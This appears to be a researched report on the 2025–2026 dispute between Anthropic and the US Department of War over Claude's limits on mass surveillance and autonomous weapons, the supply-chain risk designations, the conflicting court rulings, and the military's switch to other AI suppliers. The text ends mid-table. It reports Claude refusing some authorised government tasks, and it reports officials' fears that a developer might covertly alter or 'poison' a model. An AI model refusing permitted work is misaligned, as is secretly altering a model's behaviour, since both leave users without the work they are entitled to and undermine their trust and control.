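In January 2024 OpenAI removed a blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but still forbade customers to use its models to develop weapons or hurt people. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude that year "in connection with various military operations", according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In March 2025 the department gained access to Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies, through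 the platforms of Anthropic's partners. By July 2025 it had signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published during the dispute, Anthropic's chief executive explained the company's military work by citing the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies (Amodei, 2026). He said that Anthropic had been the first leading AI developer to put its models on the government's classified networks, where agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. He also said that it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Amodei had good reason to sound patriotic at the time, but the contracts support much of what he said about the company's military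 work.

After 18 months of vetting, a Pentagon security agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance. In June 2025 officials authorised Claude for the most tightly protected category of unclassified government data. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had not treated the usage limits as a security risk before the dispute. A clearance shows that officials trust a company with secrets, but the Pentagon could still decide later that the company's terms were unsuitable for war.

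### What the limits covered and how they worked

The commercial versions of Claude have three layers of protection. Anthropic trains the model to behave as people intend, runs separate software that can detect harmful activity and sometimes stop it, and makes customers accept a usage policy. Claude Gov's monitoring software was weaker. It gave each prompt a risk score but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

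The usage policy for military work was also looser. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In his statement, Amodei described fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" when selecting and attacking targets. He accepted weapons that automate only part of this process, like those used in Ukraine.

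Both limits were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Once it had delivered a model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it could not read the military's prompts, change the model, send a software update or switch it off. To change Claude's behaviour, it had to train a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies would test before putting it into service. If officials had used Claude to track large numbers of Americans, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak or an informant, and could then have done little except complain that the officials had broken the contract.

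The government had a better argument about training. Anthropic shapes each model before delivery, and a model can refuse a task even when the contract allows it. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary that favours the government, says the record in the Washington appeal describes Claude refusing some government requests concerning threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages that described violence. The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had similar trouble in 2025 because it was using a commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the California court saw no sign that anyone had caused it deliberately.

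These refusals look like ordinary side effects of training a model for the public, and Anthropic built Claude Gov partly to avoid them. But a commander who needs an answer during an operation will not care whether a refusal was deliberate. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the appeals court's majority opinion in September 2026, thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop the model from performing authorised tasks, ETV Bharat reports. Testing each new model would catch many such problems, but nobody can test every request that might come up in a war.

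### The "any lawful use" clause

The disagreement began during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all of its usage limits and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use the model "for all lawful uses". Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the Washington appeal, dates the demand to September 2025 and says the Pentagon had never objected to the limits before. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

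Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general policy on 9 January 2026. In a memorandum published by the Department of War (2026), he ordered officials to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". After that, exempting Anthropic would have meant making an exception to a rule that applied to every supplier.

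An "any lawful use" clause changes who can alter the limits. Under Anthropic's policy, the Pentagon needed the company's consent to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, whatever the law allowed. Under the clause, the permitted uses grow or shrink as Congress, the courts and the president change the law. The Pentagon's lawyers would usually decide first whether a use was legal, and when the work was classified, few outsiders could challenge them. The clause would also spare officers who work with models from several companies from having to learn a different list of forbidden uses for each one.

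The rest of the memorandum explains some of the urgency. The department issued it and two others that day to set an AI agenda that *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, calls "wartime‑speed". Hegseth wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend). One of his seven priority projects would develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it. The memorandum does not propose removing people from those steps, but it suggests that a ban on autonomous weapons could soon have affected real programmes.

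### What each side argued

Amodei negotiated mainly with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael had become known as an aggressive dealmaker at Uber, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Turns to Ex-Uber Executive in Anthropic Feud Over AI* (2026). The two men discussed both limits in detail by email.

Anthropic argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. In his statement, Amodei gave the example of records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, which the government can already buy without a warrant. Each record may reveal little, and until recently nobody had enough analysts to study them all. AI could automatically combine them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life, and do so for the whole population. If that is legal, a promise to obey the law does not protect Americans from it. Amodei supported "lawful foreign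 intelligence" work, so his argument did not extend to foreigners who might face the same treatment.

His objection to autonomous weapons was mostly technical. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models made too many mistakes to be trusted with the decision to kill. An error could kill American troops or civilians. He offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, and said it had not accepted. In an email of 15 January he wrote that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and that he was not second-guessing how the military ran its operations.

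As a supplier, Anthropic had a stronger case on weapons than on surveillance, because a manufacturer usually knows more than its customers about how its product fails. The Pentagon could answer that it tests weapons itself and takes responsibility for them. On surveillance, Anthropic had no special expertise in how much privacy Americans should have. It was making a political argument that any citizen could make to Congress, but it could also withhold a product the government wanted.

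The Pentagon thought the limits would give a private company power over military decisions. Michael complained that Anthropic's terms "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". Hegseth later accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over operations, and wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The concern applies even if Anthropic acts in good faith, because someone has to decide what counts as mass surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the answer won't always be obvious. For example, a ship's defences might use AI to choose which incoming aircraft to shoot down first. If the crew and the supplier disagree about whether the contract allows this, the crew can't wait for lawyers to settle it.

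A negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025 made this worry worse. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of the limits. He later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Anthropic denied asking for such a role, and the California court found no evidence that it had sought any control beyond the usage policy. The two accounts may describe the same offer. Anthropic could have meant exceptions to make its limits more flexible, while Michael took the offer to mean that officers would need a company's permission in an emergency. If he reported the offer correctly, he had a point, because a procedure that requires a phone call is of little use against an incoming missile.

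Amodei also told the Pentagon that he knew of no case in which the limits had obstructed an operation. But Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so it might not have known if officers had given up on a task because the contract forbade it. Still, Anthropic said in its brief that the Pentagon had been satisfied with Claude and had expanded its use.

Amodei was willing to lose the Pentagon's business rather than drop the limits. In his public statement he promised a "smooth transition to another provider", with Claude available on Anthropic's terms until the switch was complete. This makes it hard to argue that Anthropic was coercing the armed forces. Replacing Claude would still be slow and inconvenient, because the military and its contractors had built it into many of their systems.

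### The Venezuela operation

In February 2026, news outlets claimed that the military had used Claude in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. They also said that someone at Anthropic had later raised the matter with Palantir, the contractor through which the Pentagon used Claude. The story damaged Anthropic because it seemed to confirm the Pentagon's fear that a supplier would start judging individual missions.

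The court record contains much less detail. The California judgment refers to an "Operation Incident" without naming the country or the contractor. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael wrote that "Anthropic leadership questioned the use of their technology" during active military operations, although its contract clearly permitted that use. In a sworn declaration two weeks later, he traced this to one comment an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software supplier. The administrative record does not show whether the executive was questioning the operation's legality or morality, or only Claude's ability to do the work. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the operation.

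Nobody disputes that Amodei told the Pentagon, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company had no objection to how the military had used its tools in that operation. He also wrote in his statement that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations". The available evidence does not show that Anthropic refused to support the raid. Officials might reasonably have been alarmed to hear that a supplier's executive was asking another contractor about a sensitive mission, but asking a question is very different from trying to interfere.

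### The ultimatum of 24 February

By then the negotiation was partly public. In January Amodei published an essay that called for "bright red lines" against AI-enabled totalitarianism, including in democracies, and on 12 February he discussed the subject with The New York Times. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars". Amodei and Michael both complained in their emails about the "noise" in the press. Michael later cited Anthropic's dealings with the press as a reason to consider the company hostile, although the Pentagon had also been speaking publicly.

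Amodei met Hegseth in Washington on 24 February. The only detailed account comes from Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, but the government has not disputed it. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He did not say that Claude was insecure or unsafe. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" and threatened it with two possible penalties:

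- The Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products on national security grounds, and would prevent it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency.
- Alternatively, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

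Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory" because one treated his company as a danger and the other treated its product as indispensable. Both can be true, since an army that depends on a product has reason to fear that its supplier might withhold it. But carrying out the first threat would have driven Claude out of military systems, while carrying out the second would have forced Anthropic to keep it there. Hegseth's willingness to consider both suggests that he cared most about getting Anthropic to agree.

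The Pentagon sent revised terms before the deadline, but Anthropic said they made virtually no progress on either limit, according to Finviz, a financial news site. On 26 February Amodei published his refusal. He acknowledged that the Pentagon had the right to choose suppliers "most aligned with their vision", asked it to reconsider, and said the threats "do not change our position". Anthropic now stood to lose its $200 million agreement and perhaps far more, which it could have avoided by deleting two restrictions it had no technical means of enforcing.

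### The orders and the formal designations

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. He accused Anthropic of trying to make the military obey its terms of service "instead of our Constitution".

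About an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal". He also went beyond ending its military contracts, declaring that no contractor, supplier or partner of the armed forces could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have covered Google and Amazon, two Pentagon contractors that each own at least a tenth of Anthropic's stock. Yet Hegseth also ordered Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months while the military moved to "a better and more patriotic service". Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

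Several other agencies acted quickly, though few of them had any part in the argument about weapons or surveillance. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Claude on its AI platform that Friday, and the federal personnel office blocked access to it. State Department officials wrote to one another about cancelling "everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use Claude the next day, and the Treasury announced on Monday that it was ending all use of the company's products.

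The Pentagon wrote its justification, a four-page memorandum by Michael dated 2 March, only after Hegseth had announced the result. Michael argued that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a war. In his view, the risk had grown as the company insisted on its terms, sought an approval role, turned hostile in the press and questioned a military operation. The government repeated the argument in a court filing that month, warning that continued access for Anthropic would create "unacceptable risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. But the danger of sudden sabotage is hard to reconcile with the record on Claude Gov, which shows that Anthropic could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

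Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March under two statutes, and courts later disagreed about whether he had used them lawfully. Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Hegseth's letter reached Anthropic at 8:48 that evening, according to the company's complaint as reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*.

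The formal action was narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) told customers the next day that the action affected only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so a company that made parts for fighter aircraft could still use Claude in its other business. The exclusion from military work was nearly complete. The Pentagon cancelled its agreement with Anthropic, told its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days, and required contractors to stop using them in department work.

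## What the courts decided about the blacklisting of Anthropic

Hegseth's two designations of Anthropic led to two lawsuits with opposite results. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco held one designation unlawful, along with the orders that Trump and Hegseth had posted online. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other. The Pentagon could therefore still exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it.

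### Two statutes and two definitions of risk

Anthropic filed both challenges on 9 March. It brought the first in a federal trial court, where it could also contest the two social media posts. The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends such disputes straight to the D.C. Circuit, so Anthropic petitioned that court.

Congress passed the older statute in 2010. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, legislators worried that the globalisation of the technology industry had exposed military systems to attack. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the threat as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The 2018 Act defines risk more broadly, according to a comparison in National Law Review.

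| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 2010 | 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What they might do it to | a national security system | covered information-technology products |
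| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | designation set aside | designation upheld, 2–1 |

Anthropic had stated its two limits openly and trained Claude in ways the Pentagon knew about, so it is hard to call the company an adversary plotting sabotage. But it is a "person", and whether it "manipulates" Claude depends on how broadly a judge reads that verb.

### Judge Lin on retaliation

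On 26 March Lin issued an injunction that suspended the two posts and the section 3252 designation while the case continued. Both sides later agreed that she could make a final decision on the written record, according to Parloff, who covered the hearing for Lawfare. Her decision runs to 59 pages.

Anthropic's main claim was that the government had punished it for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. To succeed, a company must show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government then loses unless it proves that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

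Government lawyers answered that the case involved no protected speech, only a disagreement over contract terms. Lin rejected this argument because bargaining with the government can raise questions of great public concern, as the Supreme Court held in a 2018 case about public-sector unions. She considered the proper limits on the government's use of AI to be such a question. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter other companies from speaking.

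Lin inferred the motive mainly from the officials' own words. Hegseth had attacked the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memorandum, the only analysis behind the designation, listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the company had become a greater risk. Trump and Hegseth had both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, which Lin took to mean public pressure because the private talks had been courteous. That reading is debatable, since Trump complained in the same sentence about being forced to obey the company's terms of service and may have meant its bargaining position.

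The government's better argument was that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in silence. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and the measures came only after it rejected the Pentagon's terms. Lin gave three answers:

- The Pentagon had accepted the limits for two years without doubting the company's trustworthiness.
- Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public.
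- The government had told her that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said, so signing the contract would not have removed the supposed danger.

The last answer exposes a contradiction in the government's case, but it does not prove that speech was the motive. On 24 February, two days before Amodei published his refusal, Hegseth offered to drop the threat if Anthropic accepted "all lawful uses", which suggests that the contract mattered a great deal. The breadth of the measures is stronger evidence of punishment. A dispute over military contract terms does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sold goods to the army could not do unrelated business with Anthropic.

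Courts give the government more freedom to react to speech when it acts as an employer or customer. Lin held that this rule did not apply, because the measures went far beyond ending a contract, but added that Anthropic would have won under it anyway. The government had to show a real security interest, and its conduct undermined its claim to have one. Lin pointed to Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act and to Michael's email saying a deal was close. Since April, White House officials had also been discussing joint work on Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, and news reports said the NSA had begun using it.

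At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether cancelling a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not answer yes or no.

### The missing warning

Anthropic also won under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to follow fair procedure before taking away certain interests. A company whose reputation has been damaged must also have lost something it had a legal right to, such as the chance to compete for government work on equal terms. Lin found that Anthropic had suffered both harms.

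She relied heavily on a decision the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier. That court held that the Pentagon should have given the company Hesai notice and a chance to respond before putting it on a public list of "Chinese military companies". Anthropic had known that the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued.

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Michael's fear of sabotage during an operation rested on a misunderstanding of the technology that Anthropic "could have readily dispelled". Earlier notice to the company might therefore have made a difference.

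The government replied that Anthropic could ask for reconsideration or go to court afterwards. A chance to object afterwards can be enough in an emergency. For example, a suspected terrorist group could move its money if officials warned that they were about to freeze it. But Hegseth had ordered Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months, which makes an emergency hard to believe. The government had no need to protect secrets either, since it filed the whole administrative record on the public docket.

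Lin accepted that the Pentagon can often use section 3252 without warning the target, because the target is a foreign company with no due process rights or because the danger is urgent. She found that neither reason applied to Anthropic.

### Why the section 3252 designation failed

Michael had written that Anthropic's contract terms amounted to an "operational veto" and that this "triggers the legal definition" of a supply-chain risk. Lin disagreed. She read the statute as aimed at covert acts such as hiding malicious code in a product, and Anthropic had bargained openly. She wrote that a supplier does not become an adversary "whenever it asks probing questions or stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

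In court the government linked the contract dispute to sabotage in a different way, arguing that a company so hostile to the Pentagon might secretly "poison" a future model if it could not get its way. It also argued that judges should defer to the Pentagon's predictions of such risks. This is normally a strong argument, because a court has no intelligence staff and does not answer for a failed operation. Lin accepted that she owed the Pentagon great deference but said it still had to give some reason to suspect sabotage. Many suppliers could slip a hidden change into an update, and in her view Anthropic differed from them only in having asked questions and defended its position publicly.

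The government also said it could not just stop buying Claude, because a contractor might still build it into something the Pentagon bought. Lin replied that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memorandum, and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with firms the government has barred.

The Pentagon also skipped steps that the law required. Before using section 3252, the secretary must decide that no milder measure would work and tell Congress which milder measures he considered. Hegseth discussed no alternatives in the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees. Under the department's rules, the under secretary for intelligence should have assessed the risk, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was also negotiating the contract. The government argued that these errors made no difference, but Lin thought that fuller information might have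 changed Hegseth's mind.

Finally, Lin found the designation arbitrary because the stated reasons did not appear genuine. Michael had supplied the justification one working day after Hegseth announced the result. An official may have a preference before the formal process begins, as the Supreme Court allowed in a 2022 immigration case, but the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering.

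The Pentagon's explanation then changed. On 17 March Michael swore that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk of altered updates. By the summer, government lawyers no longer relied on the danger that had been the main basis for the designation, and wrote that access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern".

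Hegseth's order that no military contractor do any business with Anthropic was the easiest part of the case to decide. The government admitted that no statute authorised the order and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant it literally. But he never withdrew it, and contractors had reason to obey because the Pentagon could quietly stop giving them work.

### The claim Anthropic lost and the remedy

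Anthropic lost its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling every agency to stop using Claude. Lin held that the company's passing mention of four procurement statutes did not show that Trump lacked the authority. If a president later gave the same instruction in neutral language and with a plausible reason, a company would find it much harder to prove retaliation and could not rely on this ruling to show that the president lacked the power.

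A separate claim concerned the agencies that had carried out Trump's order. Lin ruled that the Pentagon and eight others, including the Treasury and the State Department, had acted without legal authority. Anthropic failed to show that five more, including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services, had taken any final decision.

Lin set aside the designation and Hegseth's order. She held that Anthropic was also entitled to a permanent injunction, because setting them aside would not have stopped agencies from acting on Trump's post again. She refused to delay the injunction for seven days, as the government had asked, because the government had already been under the temporary one for five months.

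### The D.C. Circuit upholds the other designation

The D.C. Circuit had been less receptive to Anthropic from the start. In its *Order* (2026) of 8 April, Judges Karen Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while they considered the case. MeriTalk quotes their conclusion that "the equitable balance here cuts in favor of the government". They were reluctant to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war.

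The judges' refusal to halt the designation did not decide whether it was lawful. Metz (2026), in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, reported that the judges thought Anthropic would probably suffer irreparable harm and put the case on a fast schedule. But the refusal left Anthropic with only partial protection, because Lin's injunction blocked one designation while the other continued to keep Claude out of military contracts.

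The panel was divided at the hearing on 19 May. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas and Rao doubted whether they could second-guess Hegseth. Katsas worried that Claude was unpredictable, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Henderson said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

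Katsas wrote the majority opinion in September, and Rao joined it. They decided the statutory question on the meaning of "manipulate". Anthropic had argued that the nearby words "sabotage" and "maliciously" in the definition showed that Congress was concerned with bad motives. The majority replied that people can manipulate something without meaning harm. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, citing Anthropic's later petition, reports that the majority took the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and its good intentions did not matter.

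There is some support for this reading. Congress wrote "an adversary" in 2010 and "any person" in 2018, so it presumably wanted to cover more people. Also, a soldier whose software does not carry out a command is in the same trouble whether the supplier acted from malice or conscience.

Every developer arranges and controls its model by training it, and all the leading models refuse some requests. If that is manipulation, the definition covers almost every AI company. This reading also makes the word "maliciously" nearly redundant, since anyone who adds an unwanted function to a product has manipulated it, with or without malice. The main remaining limit is that the secretary must find the risk serious enough to justify exclusion, and the majority was willing to defer to him on that. It concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the Act or the Constitution,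 as quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That is easy to accept on the statutes, because section 3252 requires an adversary and section 4713 does not, but harder to accept on the Constitution, because the majority rejected the same kinds of retaliation and due process claims that Lin had upheld.

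The two courts may have disagreed partly because they were reviewing different things. Lin judged the designation together with two angry posts that reached far beyond the Pentagon. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing one formal exclusion from military work, which looks more like a customer's decision. Its judges had already described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for that designation in an April order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy.

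The disagreement over due process is sharper. The majority held that any procedural failings were harmless because a chance to respond "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision. It was probably right about Hegseth, who had called his decision final before the formal process began. But by this reasoning, a company has the least protection when an official has already made up his mind. In the Hesai case, the same appeals court had said it "cannot presume" that a response would have made no difference.

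Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that Anthropic "did" meet the Act's definition of a risk, but this is almost certainly an error for "did not". Otherwise she would have agreed with the majority on the central question, and she had taken the opposite view at the hearing.

### How the two courts treated the same evidence

Both courts considered occasions when Claude had refused work for the government. Lin saw nothing sinister in the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The D.C. Circuit cited refusals as support for the designation even though Anthropic had since resolved them, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Each use makes sense for the statute that court was applying, because an accidental refusal is poor evidence that a company plans sabotage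 but does show that a developer's training can stop a model from doing authorised work.

Lin gave little weight to the Anthropic executive's question about a military operation because the company had taken no action, but the majority took it more seriously. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's Tussle With Trump Administration Faces Fresh Legal Setback* quotes the opinion on "material doubts" about whether Anthropic might disable its software or take "some other disastrous action".

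The majority was apparently repeating the Pentagon's account of its own alarm, though the passage reads like a finding by the court. Lin's order quotes almost the same words from Michael's memorandum. The Pentagon's account is good evidence of what officials feared, but it does not show that the fear was reasonable.

In both cases, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter a model already in use, so the two courts had little to disagree about on that point. The government argued instead that Anthropic could alter future versions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the D.C. Circuit found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. But each new version has to pass the Pentagon's tests before it enters service, and Lin noted that the government had offered no evidence that those tests would miss a hidden change.

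Rao's remark about a black box is a fair reply to that, because nobody can yet inspect a large model and be sure how it will behave in every situation. But the same is true of models from Google and OpenAI, and the government conceded to Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than theirs. That left the Pentagon's distrust of one supplier. Lin required some evidence that the distrust was justified, while the majority was satisfied by Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude and by its stated objections to some military uses.

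### Where the cases stood at the end of 2026

Neither court questioned the Pentagon's right to buy AI from another supplier. The Associated Press reports that the September ruling covers only Pentagon work and does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government. Asianet Newsable's claim that Judge Lin's ruling kept the ban lifted is only partly right, because her injunction does not cover the designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer observed that the government needed to win only once to create risks for everyone involved.

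On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or *en banc*, meaning before the full court. Its petition, as The Vanguard USA describes it, made four complaints:

- The majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor.
- Hegseth had bypassed the Act's own requirements for notice and a response.
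- The ruling conflicted with the court's earlier due process decisions.
- The majority had ignored straightforward evidence of retaliation.

Anthropic also warned that American firms could now face punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Its supporters included a former CIA director and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*).

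On 18 November, the government opposed the request for a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). That argument is hard to reconcile with a definition that covers any supplier that shapes how its product behaves. But full appeals courts rarely agree to rehear a case, and this court had not announced a decision when the government replied.

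The appeal in the California case moved more slowly. On 2 April the government appealed Lin's temporary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, so no higher court had reviewed Lin's reasoning on retaliation when she made her final decision in August.

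## What the refusal changed for the military, rival developers and Anthropic

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites two sources who said American forces used Claude in the attack and were still using it days later. The military kept access to Claude at the start of the war despite the refusal, because Trump had allowed six months to phase it out and Amodei had offered to keep supplying it.

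### How long the military took to replace Claude

Until that month, Claude was the only AI model on the military's systems for its most sensitive intelligence work and operations, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI had just agreed to supply its Grok model for "all lawful use", but defence officials admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult.

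Accounts differ on how the Pentagon used Claude. Newsmax's *US Used Anthropic's Claude AI in Iran Attacks* (2026) quotes Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, as saying the department used it to summarise documents and improve logistics. He did not say whether this included work on the war. Quartz, citing the Wall Street Journal, lists intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations. None of these tasks would have broken Anthropic's two limits as long as people decided whom to attack.

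The Pentagon was slow to replace Anthropic's products. On 17 March its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that it would take more than a month even to begin moving off those in use against Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On 1 May the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced deals with eight companies: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Not all of them were obvious replacements for Claude. Several are better known for chips or cloud computing than for AI models, and Reflection had not yet released a model.

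In September Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes him saying that everything on Maven had moved "months ago".

The BBC disputed that timing in October. A Pentagon spokesman confirmed to the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools, but several people familiar with the work said it had relied on Claude until the previous week, including for operations against Iran. La Nación's *Es oficial*, which relays the BBC's report, says these people described Claude as part of Maven. Another summary, TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, says analysts used Maven to pass satellite images and drone footage to Claude and other models, which helped identify possible targets.

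Both accounts could be partly right if some commands moved later than others. Michael wanted to show that the military could manage without Anthropic, while several of the BBC's sources were anonymous and some had already left government. Either way, the Pentagon missed its own end-of-August deadline and did not explain why. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University analyst and former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed such models are not "plug and play".

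It is hard to tell whether the replacements are worse than Claude. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster, but he had led the fight with Anthropic and was not neutral. An unnamed official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official mainly blamed the government's platform, which could not run custom agents or connect to an inbox, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

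The Pentagon also gained by ending its dependence on one model. Michael called that dependence a mistake regardless of the dispute, because any supplier might fall behind its competitors. The department was already talking to Google and OpenAI before it broke with Anthropic, but the dispute made those talks urgent.

If the Pentagon really had no plans for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, Anthropic's two limits would have denied it very little. Officials had dismissed the company's concerns on the grounds that such surveillance was already illegal and that department policy restricted autonomous weapons. Michael said that at some level people had to "trust your military to do the right thing". Officials objected to a supplier setting limits at all, and in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026) the Pentagon called all lawful use a matter of "one fundamental principle".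 The principle also had practical value, since a concession to Anthropic would have encouraged other suppliers to ask for their own restrictions.

### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI asked for restrictions and got some. The company reached its agreement on 27 February and published parts of it in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Google's terms are known only from a report by The Information. Reuters covered that report in an article carried by The Jerusalem Post, but said it could not verify it. xAI has published nothing comparable.

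| Company | Basic permission | Domestic surveillance | Autonomous weapons | Control of safety filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
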